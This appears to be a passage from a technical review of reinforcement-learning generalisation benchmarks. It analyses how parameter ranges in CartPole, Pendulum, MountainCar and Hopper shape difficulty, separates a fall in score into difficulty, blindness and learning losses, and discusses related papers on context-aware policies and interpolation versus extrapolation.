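The longest, lightest pole in E falls more slowly than any other pole in the benchmark, just as a broomstick balanced on a palm falls more slowly than a pencil. The push can also rescue it from a slightly larger lean than it can the default pole. Packer and colleagues wrote that "a very light and long pole would be more difficult to balance", but the equations imply the opposite. Each push turns a long pole only about half as much as the default pole, but gravity also turns it less, and whether the agent can recover depends on both effects.

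Short poles are the hardest to balance, and heavy poles are somewhat harder than light ones. Length matters more than mass. Making the default pole ten times shorter more than triples the rate at which it falls. Making it ten times heavier speeds the fall up by 22%, although the extra mass also makes each push less effective, and making it ten times lighter slows the fall by 3%. The benchmark's mass interval looks much wider than its length interval, but mass hardly matters in the lower half of its interval.

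The calculation also explains the perfect scores on R. No pole in R doubles its lean in fewer than 5.5 steps, so a policy that pushes towards the side on which the pole is falling has time to work. Even with the weakest push and the heaviest pole in R, the agent can bring the pole back from rest at 19 degrees. The episode ends at 12 degrees, so the agent can recover a resting pole at any angle the task permits.

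#### Weak pushes and strong ones

The push in E can be as low as 1, which can correct a lean of at most 2.9 degrees with the heaviest pole. According to the Farama Foundation, each of the four observed quantities starts at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05, so the pole may start with a lean of 0.05 radians, or 2.9 degrees, and be falling further. For a long, heavy pole, a starting angular velocity of 0.05 is equivalent to another 0.8 degrees of lean. Some episodes in E therefore start in a state from which no agent can keep the pole up.

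Very few E episodes are unsolvable. The push has to be below about 1.27, the pole has to be near the top of its mass range, and the starting angle and velocity both have to be unfavourable. Fewer than one E episode in a thousand meets all these conditions. The ends of the track may make a few more unsolvable, but still too few to affect a success rate. In about 28% of E, the push is too weak to correct every lean up to 12 degrees. These settings are solvable, but the agent has to catch the pole earlier.

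Strong pushes can also make the task harder, because the agent must push left or right at every step. With a push of 20 and the shortest, lightest pole, a single step changes the pole's angular velocity by 6 radians per second, about twenty times the change in the default task. One step later the pole has turned by almost 7 of the 12 degrees allowed. A policy can keep the pole up by alternating its pushes in the right order, but it can make almost no mistakes. Raising the force thus makes a long pole easier to balance and a very short pole harder, so a designer who widens the force interval upwards needs to know the pole's length to predict the effect.

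### Parameters that cancel

Dividing CartPole's equation through by $l$ shows that the pole's motion depends on the constants only in three combinations:

$$\frac{g}{l}, \qquad \frac{F}{Ml}, \qquad \frac{m}{M}.$$

Doubling the length, the gravity and the push together leaves all three unchanged. The longer pole falls and recovers exactly as the original did, but the cart travels twice as far, which matters if it comes near the end of the track. Doubling the push and both masses does not change the motion of the pole or the cart.

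These identities matter for libraries that vary many constants at once. MTEnv varies five in CartPole, and one of them is redundant, because the two masses and the push count only relative to one another. In stable-worldmodel's *Classic-control envs from Gymnasium with physics and visual factor variations*, a current library, gravity ranges from 4.9 to 14.7 and the cart's mass from 0.5 to 1.5. Halving gravity slows the fall exactly as much as doubling the length would, so an experimenter who varies both has in part varied one thing twice. (The match is partial because gravity also changes the largest correctable lean, which the length does not.)

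Pendulum's update rule depends on gravity, mass and length only through $g/l$ and $1/(ml^2)$. A rod with length 2, mass 0.25 and gravity 20 therefore follows exactly the same update rule as the default rod. All three constants are far from their defaults, so an experimenter who trained near the default and tested on this rod would report the result as extrapolation. A context-blind policy would score exactly what it scored on the default rod. A policy that receives the constants as extra inputs might do worse, because those values would be new to it even though the rod behaves the same.

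The 2018 version of Pendulum holds gravity fixed, so no two of its settings produce exactly the same dynamics. Changes in length and mass can still partly cancel, for example in the half of E where a long rod is light or a short one heavy. Hopper's dynamics can't be written in one line, but the same reasoning should apply loosely. Stronger motors and a denser torso have opposing effects, and in half of E's draws motor strength and torso density are either both high or both low. Those hoppers probably behave more like the default than their parameter values suggest. A sweep like the one in CARL, which changes one feature at a time, cannot detect this cancellation.

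### MountainCar, where the extreme settings were easier

MountainCar is the clearest case of a range that did not do what its designers intended. The weak car usually has to rock back and forth in a valley to gather speed for the climb. Packer and colleagues counted an episode as a success if the car reached the goal within 110 steps, and they varied the push and a parameter that they called the car's mass. Scores on the other tasks usually fell from Default to Interpolation to Extrapolation, but on MountainCar several algorithms did better on Extrapolation than on Interpolation.

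| Algorithm and network | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, feed-forward | 79.8 ± 11.4 | 84.1 ± 1.3 | 89.7 ± 0.7 |
| A2C, recurrent | 95.9 ± 4.1 | 74.8 ± 6.8 | 89.8 ± 0.8 |
| PPO, feed-forward | 100.0 ± 0.1 | 84.1 ± 0.8 | 90.2 ± 0.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO, feed-forward | 74.4 ± 37.9 | 84.9 ± 1.1 | 87.4 ± 5.1 |

In the A2C and PPO rows, agents score higher in conditions they have never met than in those they trained on. Packer and colleagues suspected that this was because E was full of easy settings, such as a light car with a strong push, which reaches the top in a few steps. To check, they drew heatmaps, as they did for Pendulum, of the rewards earned by agents trained on D, with the push on one axis and the mass on the other. Reward was higher in the regions that belong to E. The largest of these regions have a strong push, and there the trained policy drives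 the car up the hill in far fewer than 110 steps.

The equations make it possible to put numbers on this explanation, once it is clear what the parameter called mass does. The documentation in Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* gives the rule

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + (a - 1)\,F - G\cos(3x_t),$$

where $x$ is the position, $v$ the velocity, $a$ the action (0 for left, 1 for no push, 2 for right), $F = 0.001$ the force and $G = 0.0025$ the gravity. The rule contains no mass. The benchmark's default mass, however, is 0.0025, so the parameter is almost certainly the gravity constant under another name. The difference is real. A heavier car with the same engine would accelerate less under its own power and roll downhill just as before. In this rule, a higher "mass" leaves the engine's effect alone and makes the car roll downhill faster.

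The climb depends mostly on the ratio $F/G$. A car with a ratio of 1 or more can drive straight up from a standstill. At the default ratio of 0.4, the car has to rock back and forth, and a good policy needs nearly all of the 110 steps. PPO succeeded in almost every default episode, and A2C in about 80%.

In R the push runs from 0.0005 to 0.005 and the gravity constant from 0.001 to 0.005. Uniform draws from these ranges have a push-to-gravity ratio of at least 0.4 in 84% of cases. In E the push is either 0.0001 to 0.0005 or 0.005 to 0.01. The upper interval is more than twelve times as wide, so 93% of draws fall in it, and all of those have a ratio of at least 0.5. The default car is thus harder than most settings in R and nearly all in E, the reverse of the order Packer and colleagues intended.

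Suppose, crudely, that an agent succeeds whenever the ratio is at least as good as the default and fails otherwise. It would then score 84% on R and 93% on E. The Extrapolation score, which combines one test on R with two on E, would be

$$\sqrt[3]{0.84 \times 0.93 \times 0.93} \approx 0.90.$$

A2C and PPO with the feed-forward network scored 84.1% on Interpolation and 89.7% and 90.2% on Extrapolation. The rule matches these scores so closely partly by luck, because it does not account for a weaker pull also slowing the whole ride. Still, it reproduces both scores without any learning, and three training methods scored within a point of one another on R. This suggests that the missing 16% on R comes mainly from settings where 110 steps are too few, and that scores on this task measure the composition of the ranges more than the agents' skill.

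By the same arithmetic, 84% of E's draws combine a strong push with a high value of "mass", because the upper interval for mass is also much wider than the lower one. Only 8% combine a strong push with a low value. The cars with both values high are easy because the push keeps up with the pull of the hill, and because larger accelerations in both directions shorten the ride.

About 7% of the settings in E combine a weak push with strong gravity, which makes the task impossible. Gymnasium limits the car's speed to 0.07 per step. At that speed, the car enters the climb with kinetic energy of 0.00245 per unit of mass, and the strongest push in this group, 0.0005, adds about 0.0005 on the way up. Reaching the top takes two thirds of the gravity constant, which is at least 0.0033 for these settings. Rocking back and forth cannot make up the difference, because the speed limit removes any extra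 speed the car gains on the opposite slope.

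## Hard environments and poor generalisation are different things

No policy can get MountainCar's car up the hill when the push is weak and gravity is strong, so failure there is no evidence of how well an agent generalises. In most settings, the cause of a failure is less clear. An agent's average score may fall on a new set of poles because those poles are harder for any agent to balance, because the agent cannot tell which pole it has, or because it learned badly. Separating these causes takes experiments beyond measuring the average score.

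### Splitting a fall in score

Let $V^*(c)$ be the best expected score that any policy can reach in setting $c$, and let $c_0$ be the default setting. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average score of a policy $\pi$ over the test distribution $p$, and $J_{\text{blind}}$ for the highest such average that a context-blind policy can reach. Then for a learned policy $\hat\pi$,

$$V^*(c_0) - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{V^*(c_0) - \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p}[V^*(c)]}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p}[V^*(c)] - J_{\text{blind}}}_{\text{blindness}} + \underbrace{J_{\text{blind}} - J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{learning}}.$$

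The inner quantities cancel, so the identity holds for any task and any way of scoring it.

Suppose a context-blind agent scores 200 on the default setting, the best possible score there, but averages 120 over the new settings. Suppose also that the best possible average over the new settings is 170, or 150 for a context-blind policy. Of the 80 points lost, 30 are due to the difficulty of the new settings, 20 to the agent's blindness to the setting and 30 to imperfect learning. Better training of a context-blind policy can recover at most the 30 points due to learning. Recovering the 20 points due to blindness requires an agent that sees the setting or can infer it during the episode. No agent can recover the 30 points due to difficulty. A second agent that also falls from 200 to 120 has generalised perfectly if 120 is the best any policy can average on its new settings.

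The difficulty loss can be negative, as on MountainCar, where most of the extreme settings were easier than the default. The blindness loss is never negative, because no policy can beat the best policy for a given setting at that setting. The learning loss is also never negative if the learned policy is context-blind, but it can be negative if the policy has memory, because such a policy can do better than every context-blind one.

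The learning loss includes both the effect of training on different settings and the faults of the learning algorithm. It is measured against the best context-blind policy for the test settings, which an ideal learner would find by practising on those settings. If an agent trained directly on the test settings reaches 140 in the example, 20 of the 30 points come from having trained on other settings and 10 from imperfect learning. The 2018 benchmark contains the runs for this comparison, because Packer and colleagues also trained and tested agents on E.

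Researchers more often report the *generalisation gap*, which Kirk and colleagues define as a policy's average return on the training settings minus its average return on the test settings. It is easy to compute, but it combines all three losses. If the test settings are harder than the training settings, the gap is large even for a perfect agent. A policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero because it is equally bad everywhere. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging methods mainly by test performance, and using the gap to break ties or to inform users who care more about predictable performance than high performance.

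### Specialists and the optimality gap

Removing the difficulty loss requires an estimate of $V^*(c)$ for every test setting. Benjamins and colleagues define the *optimality gap* as

$$\mathcal{OG} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}\left[G_{c,\pi^*} - G_{c,\pi}\right],$$

where $G_{c,\pi}$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in setting $c$ and $G_{c,\pi^*}$ is the best return possible there. In the example the gap is 170 − 120 = 50, the sum of the blindness and learning losses. An impossible setting adds nothing to it, because the best possible policy fails there too.

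For most tasks nobody knows the best possible return. Benjamins and colleagues propose to approximate it by sampling settings and training a separate agent, a *specialist*, on each one. They acknowledge that a specialist may not reach the best performance achievable in its setting, and that the estimate depends on how many settings the researcher samples.

Too small a sample makes the estimate noisy, so it could come out too high or too low, but a weak specialist always makes the gap look too small. If the specialists in the example averaged 160 instead of 170, the measured gap would be 40. Packer and colleagues found that agents trained on R sometimes beat agents trained on D at the default task, so a specialist isn't a safe upper bound. The problem is probably worst in hard settings, where an agent trained on nothing else may never get a success to learn from.

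Benjamins and colleagues tried the method on two tasks. For CartPole they drew 64 pole lengths uniformly between 0.25 and 0.75, and for Pendulum 64 rod lengths between 1 and 2.2. On each task, one generalist trained on all 64 lengths in rotation, without seeing the length. Another 64 agents, the specialists, trained on one length each. The CartPole agents used C51, which predicts the whole distribution of future reward for each action, and the Pendulum agents used SAC. Each agent then played ten episodes in every setting it had trained on.

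On CartPole the generalist scored at least 30 points below the specialists on the mean, the median and the mean of the middle half of the scores. It also completed around 40% fewer episodes. The effect on Pendulum was similar but smaller. The comparison with specialists is important on Pendulum because longer rods are harder to lift, so even a perfect agent would get lower returns on them. Comparing with the default rod would have made the generalist look worse than it was.

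The test used only settings seen in training, so it measured the performance lost by using one policy for 64 poles. It doesn't show how much of that is blindness loss and how much is learning loss, but the 2018 benchmark helps. Its R version of CartPole uses the same range of lengths, and context-blind policies trained with A2C and PPO succeeded there in every test episode. Over 200 steps, a context-blind policy can therefore do practically as well as any specialist on these poles, and the blindness loss is close to zero. (The inference is weaker for 500-step episodes, which give the cart more time to drift off the track.) Most of the 30 points that the C51 generalist lost must therefore be a learning loss. The generalist divided its practice among 64 poles, while each specialist practised on only one. Benjamins and colleagues conclude that training one agent to solve all the poles is a significant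 challenge. The evidence supports that, but it does not show that hiding the length made the task harder.

### Measuring difficulty without any learning

Specialists are trained agents, so any estimate based on them depends on the training algorithm. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, avoid this by giving small neural networks random weights, running them on the task without training them, and looking at the distribution of scores. They measure a task's difficulty by the share of random networks that solve it.

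Oller and colleagues tested networks with no hidden layer, one hidden layer of four units, and two such layers. For each shape, they drew the weights of 10,000 networks from a standard normal distribution and ran every network for 20 episodes. More than 3% of the networks without a hidden layer solved CartPole, which meant averaging above 195 out of 200, so random guessing would solve it in about 33 tries on average. They call the task trivial. On Pendulum, the best random network averaged −635, far below the −140 they counted as solved.

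A designer could use this method to help choose ranges. Running the same random networks on each candidate setting would show where successes become rarer, without relying on an agent trained on the default. Because all of these networks are context-blind, if one of them balanced every sampled pole, that would also prove that a single context-blind policy is enough for those poles, even if no training algorithm had found it.

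However, if none of 10,000 random networks succeeds, the true share of networks that would succeed is probably below 3 in 10,000, but the task could be impossible or merely hard to guess. Pendulum's default rod is hard to guess, yet A2C learned to control it in every run of the 2018 benchmark. Guessing can also miss a difference in difficulty. *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) varied the length of a simulated one-link robot arm that has to reach a target, using a 1-metre and a 1.65-metre version. SAC learned the shorter arm faster and to a higher return, but the random networks' score distributions, rescaled to a common range, were too similar to show which arm was harder.

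Reducing the distributions to a single number has not solved the problem either. *Policy Information Capacity* (2021) proposed measuring how much information a network's weights carry about its return, on the idea that a task is easier when the choice of policy strongly affects the outcome. Nkhumise and colleagues computed this quantity for their arms with a reward that grew as the arm approached the target. A higher value should mean an easier task, and the values were about 4.0 for the short arm, 4.15 for the long one and 4.2 for an arm with two links. SAC showed the opposite order, with the two-link arm hardest and the short arm easiest, and two joints are harder to control than one. A related measure, based on how often a random network behaves optimally, rated the two-link arm as easier when the only reward came on reaching the target, although SAC alone could not learn that version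 at all. Nkhumise and colleagues suspect that random guessing is the cause, since good policies may occupy a tiny region of the weights that random draws rarely hit. They also point out that the method ignores exploration, which is often what makes a task hard to learn.

### The principle of unchanged optimality

The blindness loss arises when different settings call for different actions in the same state. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives a toy example in which the setting is 0 or 1, the action is 0 or 1, and the agent earns a point only if the two differ. A specialist always earns the point. If both settings are equally likely, a context-blind policy averages half a point whatever it does. If setting 1 comes up 90% of the time, always choosing action 0 earns 0.9 on average. The blindness loss is thus 0.5 under the first distribution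 and 0.1 under the second, although the settings and rewards are the same. Designers who choose a range and a way of sampling from it also choose how much a context-blind agent must lose.

Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, argue that a benchmark should have one policy that is optimal in every training, validation and test environment. They draw the idea from image classification, where researchers routinely flip or darken the training pictures. A darkened picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog, so one classifier can label every version correctly. Changing the background textures of a game such as CoinRun is similar, because the best move stays the same. Giving a simulator different random starting positions also satisfies the principle, since the best policy for the original task is the best one from every start.

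If the physics changes and the agent can't observe the change, the problem can stop being a Markov decision process from the agent's point of view, because the observation leaves out something that determines the next state. Irpan and Song's example is the family of simulated robots that includes Hopper. Gravity and friction affect accelerations, which the agent cannot work out from the joints' positions and velocities at a single moment. A context-blind policy therefore has to respond the same way under weak and strong gravity, even though the best responses differ.

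#### Why sight of the setting guarantees an optimal policy

Benjamins and colleagues prove the same point. They call a policy optimal for a family of settings only if it is optimal in each, and they show that such a policy is guaranteed to exist only if policies can depend on the setting as well as the state.

The argument starts with two settings and an optimal policy for the first. If that policy's action is also optimal in every state the second setting can reach, one policy serves both settings, and any state that only the second setting can reach can take that setting's best action. Otherwise there is a *conflict state*, in which the two settings need different actions. If no policy is optimal in both settings, no context-blind policy can be optimal for the family, because it would have to be optimal in both. A policy that sees the setting can follow the best policy for that setting,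 so it can be optimal for the family.

The theorem does not rule out an optimal context-blind policy in a particular benchmark, and it does not quantify the loss when there is none. Benjamins and colleagues note that a policy may also avoid conflict states. Whether a conflict matters depends heavily on the score. CartPole gives 1 point per step while the pole stays up, so every policy that never drops the pole is optimal. Many policies can do this for any given pole, and some can do it for a wide range of poles. Pendulum's return penalises every lean and every torque, so even slightly different rods need slightly different torques, and a context-blind policy is very unlikely to be optimal for all of them. The conflict nearly vanishes under the 2018 success rate, which tolerates wide leans.

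#### Restoring the principle

Irpan and Song propose giving the policy the information it needs to choose the best action. The direct way is to append the parameter to the state, which they describe as conceptual but impractical. Alternatively, the policy can infer the parameter from the episode's history. They cite Yu and colleagues, who trained a policy that received the true parameters, then a second model that estimated them from recent states and actions at test time. They also cite Peng and colleagues, whose policy learned to represent the simulator's parameters in its memory without any instruction to do so. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) also uses an agent that infers hidden properties, such as gravity and friction, from its interactions.

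Pendulum shows how little history can be enough. Its update rule has two unknown coefficients, $A = 3g/2l$ and $B = 3/ml^2$, and every step provides one equation,

$$\frac{\dot\theta_{\text{new}} - \dot\theta}{\Delta t} = A\sin\theta + B\tau.$$

The agent knows every term in the equation except $A$ and $B$. Two steps with different angles or torques give two equations, which determine both unknowns unless the speed limit interferes. In principle, a policy with memory can identify the rod within a tenth of a second and act like a specialist from then on. On a real robot, with noisy sensors and feet that hit the ground, the estimate would take longer and stay uncertain.

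A policy still has to learn to use its memory. PPO with a recurrent network failed on most of the default tasks in 2018, so its memory had little chance to help with the varied ones. Irpan and Song note that appending the parameter, stacking recent observations and using a recurrent network each define a different set of possible policies, so a difference between two agents may come from the information they can use and not from how well they learn.

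### When a compromise is good enough

One objection to the principle is that a company deploying a robot may want a single policy that works acceptably on every floor, even if a specialist would do better on a particular one. Irpan and Song partly agree. They grant that maximising the average score over all settings, which always has a solution, may be sufficient in practice if the aim is a robust policy. Their remaining objection is mostly theoretical. Analyses of generalisation often assume that training finds an optimum, but if the settings conflict, the best policy for a small training sample may exploit the particular settings in it and differ from the best policy for the whole distribution.

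Biedenkapp points out that an agent trained on randomly varied settings, without knowing which one it is in, learns to do well on average but can be suboptimal in each individual setting. An agent trained against the worst case becomes even more cautious, and its average score falls further.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that an agent in unfamiliar conditions should sometimes do things that no specialist would do. They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. Peeking through every window works 95% of the time in any zoo. Reading the map works perfectly in the training zoos, because the robot can memorise those maps, so standard training teaches it to read the map. In a new zoo the robot may misread the map, and unless it reads at least 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek, even though peeking isn't the best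 strategy in any training zoo.

They tested the idea on a task in which the agent has to name the item of clothing in a picture, loses a point for every wrong answer, and keeps guessing until it is right. An agent trained in the standard way learned to give the same answer at every step. On unfamiliar pictures it repeated its mistakes, and it did worse than agents that guessed at random after a first error or worked through the remaining labels in order. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 80% to "shirt" and 20% to "coat". If it always answers "shirt", it loses 4 points on average in a 20-step episode, whereas an agent given the label would lose none. An agent that remembers its first answer and switches to "coat" if "shirt" is wrong loses 0.2 points on average. Without memory, the best strategy is to answer at random in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, which means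 "shirt" two thirds of the time and "coat" one third, and loses 0.8 points on average.

For a robot, the equivalent of peeking might be a small trial push to find out how heavy a load is. A specialist would skip the push because it already knows the load. An agent that makes the push therefore scores slightly below the specialists, although it may be acting as well as possible with the information it has.

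So the reply holds when the setting will also be hidden in use. Kirk and colleagues point out that a simulator's parameters are known, but those of the real robot usually aren't available when it is deployed, so a policy trained in simulation that relies on receiving them may be useless. The blindness loss is then part of the problem, and it is unreasonable to count it against the agent. Irpan and Song's principle is therefore too strict as an entry requirement for benchmarks, since it would exclude some of the most realistic ones. It does show that a benchmark with conflicting settings needs a reference other than the specialists. In the running example, 150 is the best a context-blind agent can score, so reporting that score as 20 points short of the optimum is misleading.

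### What happened when agents saw the setting

If agents do worse when the setting is hidden, showing it should help. Benjamins and colleagues tested this by adding the setting to the observation. Some runs included all the parameters that CARL can vary, and others included only the one that was changing.

On Walker, a simulated two-legged figure, they varied the viscosity of the medium from 1 to 2.5 times its default. Agents given the setting learned faster and more steadily and finished with higher returns. On 200 test settings, agents without this information failed far more often. Only the agents given the viscosity but not the fixed constants learned the varied task without a large drop in test performance. The comparison used five random seeds.

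On Pendulum, with 20 seeds and rod lengths from 1 to 2.2 times the default, showing agents the rod length made no meaningful difference to their mean return. Agents that saw the length did better on some unseen lengths and far worse on others. The averages were also very uncertain because some runs never found a useful policy. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* found an advantage for informed policies in runs that varied gravity and mass as well as length.

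When Benjamins and colleagues varied gravity together with pole length, agents that were not given the two values did much better than agents that were. They suspect that the two changes cancel out, so an agent does not need to know either value. This fits the equations, in which gravity and length matter mainly through their ratio. An agent that receives both values has the extra task of learning that many combinations are nearly equivalent.

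None of this contradicts the theorem, which compares the best possible policies, whereas an experiment compares the policies that training finds. Showing the agent the setting can remove the blindness loss, but it can also increase the learning loss, because the network has more inputs and must learn to use them. If the best informed policy scores 170 and the best context-blind policy scores 150, an informed agent with a learning loss of 50 and a context-blind agent with a learning loss of 30 both score 120.

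The tuning results are consistent with this. Benjamins and colleagues searched for good learning rates, discount factors and update intervals on Pendulum, Acrobot and a lunar-landing task, varying the settings only narrowly. The search found good values more often and more reliably when the agent did not see the setting. Biedenkapp, who also worked on CARL, now describes appending the setting to the observation as "no silver bullet", noting that it may require very different hyperparameters and that how well it works depends on the algorithm. A fair comparison would tune each kind of agent separately. The alternatives he reviews include hypernetworks, in which one network takes the setting as input and outputs some or all of the policy network's weights.

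Benjamins and colleagues report that, across CARL's tasks as a whole, extra information about the setting usually improved both training and test performance. But even if informed and uninformed agents perform the same, the settings may still conflict, because the informed agent may have failed to use the information.

### A shared policy can exist and still be hard to find

A benchmark that satisfies Irpan and Song's principle perfectly has zero blindness loss, but its learning loss may still be very large. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) study how many steps of experience an algorithm needs to find one policy that does well across a family of environments, and their main result is negative.

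They begin with a classical bound. Scale rewards so that no episode can earn more than 1 in total, and let $H$ be the number of steps in an episode. If the reward for the same state and action never differs by more than $\xi_r$ between two environments, and the distributions over next states never differ by more than $\xi_{tr}$, then the value of any policy in the two environments differs by at most

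$$H(\xi_r + \xi_{tr}).$$

Generalisation is easy when both differences are much smaller than $1/H$, because a policy that is good in one environment is nearly as good in the others.

Differences of about $1/H$ between environments, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, are enough to make generalisation hard. Malik and colleagues construct families of environments in which a single policy is optimal from the starting state in every environment. Each environment is easy to solve on its own, and the algorithm may try any action in any state without having to get there first. Even so, the number of tries needed to find a policy within 0.25 of the best simple one can grow exponentially, as the smaller of $|A|^H$ and $2^d$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $d$ is the number of features that describe a state and action. The construction is a branching tree of action sequences.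 Each environment has its own good route that is easy to find, and small differences in reward hide the one route that is good in all of them. With two actions and 20 steps, the tree has about a million routes. The result also holds when the environments share the same rewards and differ slightly in their dynamics, as they do when a simulator's masses or lengths change.

This is a worst case, and CartPole is far from it, since A2C and PPO found policies for the whole of R within 15,000 episodes. Malik and colleagues' measure of similarity also fits physics simulators poorly. The standard measure of difference between two distributions equals 1, its maximum, whenever they have no outcome in common. In a simulator without randomness, poles of length 0.50 and 0.51 lead from the same state to different next states, so the measure equals 1 and the classical bound gives no useful guarantee, even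 though any sensible policy would treat the two poles alike.

The positive result needs a stronger condition: one policy must be near-optimal in every environment from every state, including states that a good policy would never visit. An algorithm can then build a shared policy step by step, trying every action in a sample of environments, estimating the reward still available after each one, and keeping the action with the best average. The number of tries grows only polynomially with the number of steps and actions. Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, turn a related idea into a training method that looks for a representation of the state from which one rule for choosing actions is optimal in all the training environments. They report better performance on unseen environments in small control and grid problems, and in a task where a robot opens doors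 with different physical properties.

Malik and colleagues' guarantee also requires all the environments to share the same deterministic dynamics and differ only in their rewards. Lengths, masses and friction change the dynamics, so the guarantee covers none of the varied tasks in the 2018 benchmark. For these tasks, the size of the learning loss has to be measured by experiment, and it depends on which settings the agent trained on and how far the test settings are from them.

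## Inside, outside and between the training ranges

It is easy to tell whether a test setting is near the training settings or far from them when only one parameter varies. When two or three vary, a setting can be near or far in many ways, and the 2018 benchmark covers only some of them. In its varied tests, either every parameter is within its R range or every parameter is outside it.

### New draws from a familiar distribution

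An agent that trains on R gets a new setting at every reset, so it meets 15,000 settings in 15,000 episodes. The RR test then draws 1,000 more from the same intervals, so for practical purposes the agent has already practised on every test setting. On Pendulum, the closest training rod to a given test rod typically differs from it by about 0.002 in length and mass, on intervals 0.5 wide. On Hopper, where the same number of draws covers three parameters, the typical distance to the nearest training setting is about 2% of the interval width.

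RR therefore measures how well an agent does on its own training distribution. PPO's 39.7% on Hopper means that it failed about three in five episodes on robots drawn from the distribution it had trained on. The cause may be the difficulty of the task, the agent's inability to observe the settings, or poor learning, but it can't be a change in the distribution of settings, because training and testing used the same one. Kirk and colleagues make the same point about generated game levels. If an agent trains on the full distribution and the test uses a few held-out seeds, the test "does not test for zero-shot generalisation beyond avoiding memorising". They still want it to become the standard test throughout reinforcement learning, since testing on the training environment is weaker still.

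When an agent trains on a fixed, finite set of conditions, its test scores can fall below its training scores. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 1 to 100 random seeds and tested them on 100 others. A seed determined the starting state of an episode or, for simulated robot arms, the position of the goal. On Acrobot, agents with few training seeds did worse on the test seeds than on the training seeds, but the gap closed at around 10 training seeds. On CartPole, there was no gap when the agent observed the usual four numbers, but there was one when it observed screen pixels. In Thrower, where an arm throws a ball into a box, the average test return rose from −101 with one training seed to −53 with five and −50 with 100. In a harder version, with five boxes of which only one earns a reward,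 the gap remained at 100 seeds.

Zhang and colleagues also studied how the overfitting happens by scrambling part of the reward during training, differently for each seed. An agent trained on one seed memorised the scrambled reward, but an agent trained on 100 seeds could not, and learned the underlying true reward instead.

Their seeds changed an episode's start or goal but not masses or lengths, so the figure of 10 seeds doesn't apply to pole lengths. A context-blind policy probably has less to memorise when physical constants vary, because it cannot tell from the current state which training pole it is balancing. A policy that sees the setting, or infers it through memory, could learn a separate response to each training pole and do badly on the poles in between. This matters for CARL, whose experiments use 128 sampled settings unless Benjamins and colleagues specify otherwise.

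Keeping the sets separate also does not guarantee that the test differs much from the training. In *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) object that popular benchmarks such as CartPole and MountainCar test agents under the conditions they trained in. For agents that learn by copying demonstrations, they propose a generator of small mazes that checks each new maze against all the others, so that no maze appears twice within or across the training, evaluation and test sets. However, they warn that two small mazes with different walls may share the same route from start to goal. The last part of this section shows that two rods can differ in the same superficial way.

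### What lies between R and E

No test episode in the benchmark combines a normal value of one parameter with an extreme value of another, though such combinations make up at least half of the parameter space. On Pendulum, length and mass each run from 0.5 to 1.5 across R and E, which gives a square with an area of 1. R is a box with an area of 0.25, and E is four corner boxes of 0.25 by 0.25, which also total 0.25. The remaining half of the square is in neither R nor E.

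The same calculation for the tasks with three parameters gives these shares of the full box, which spans each parameter's lowest to highest value.

| Task | Inside R | In E's corners | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| CartPole | 13% | 12% | 75% |
| Hopper | 11% | 14% | 75% |

R and E together cover a smaller share of the parameter space as the number of parameters grows. If R takes half of each parameter's full range and there are $d$ parameters, that share is $2^{1-d}$, or about 0.2% with ten parameters.

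The missing settings are arguably the ones a deployed robot is most likely to encounter. Benjamins and colleagues mention a robot whose joints stiffen from poor maintenance. Its friction drifts out of the normal range while its motors and weight stay the same. Packer and colleagues meant E to represent the edge cases of deployment, but neither R nor E includes a hopper whose only fault is worn joints.

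A policy that succeeds at every corner of the parameter ranges may also succeed at the missing settings between them. This is somewhat plausible for Pendulum, because the torque needed to hold the rod rises steadily with both length and mass, so a long rod of normal mass is easier to lift than one that is both long and heavy. But E is a single average, which can hide failures concentrated in one corner. A 90% success rate on Pendulum's E could mean a few failures in every corner, or failure on two fifths of the long, heavy rods and on nothing else. For Hopper, it isn't clear from the equations whether difficulty rises steadily along each parameter.

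Because of this omission, the benchmark also doesn't show how success declines as more parameters move outside their training ranges. It tests an agent trained on R with either no parameters outside or all of them outside. On Hopper, settings with exactly one parameter outside fill 36% of the full box and settings with exactly two fill 39%, and success could begin to fall in either group.

Researchers don't agree on what to call these settings. For example, an agent trained on R might be tested on a hopper with normal power and density but a joint friction of 1.3. Kirk and colleagues would call this extrapolation along one factor. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "interpolation" when every value lies within the training limits and "extrapolation" when every value lies outside them, and treats mixed cases like this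 one as a combination of the two. Benjamins and colleagues use "interpolation" if at least part of the setting lies within the training distribution, so they would count this test as interpolation. Anyone comparing "interpolation" results between papers has to check which definition each one uses.

### One zero makes the score zero

The Extrapolation score is a geometric mean, so a zero in any of its components makes the whole score zero. PPO scored 0.0 on Pendulum because the agents trained on D had never learned the default task. Its Interpolation score of 31.8 means that some of the agents trained on R could control many of the rods, and they may well have controlled some of the rods in E too, but the Extrapolation score cannot reflect this.

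Near zero, the score is also very sensitive to luck. If DE and RE are both 80% and DR is 0%, the score is 0, but a single success in the 1,000 DR episodes would raise it to 8.6%.

A Default score of zero does not always lead to an Extrapolation score of zero. On MountainCar, PPO with the recurrent network never reached the hilltop in time at the default setting, yet it scored 63.4 on Interpolation and 15.9 ± 31.7 on Extrapolation. The Extrapolation standard deviation is about twice the mean, which is the most it can be for five non-negative scores and requires four of them to be zero. So four runs scored 0 and one scored about 79. An agent that fails at the default can still do well in E on this task, since most of E is easier than the default.

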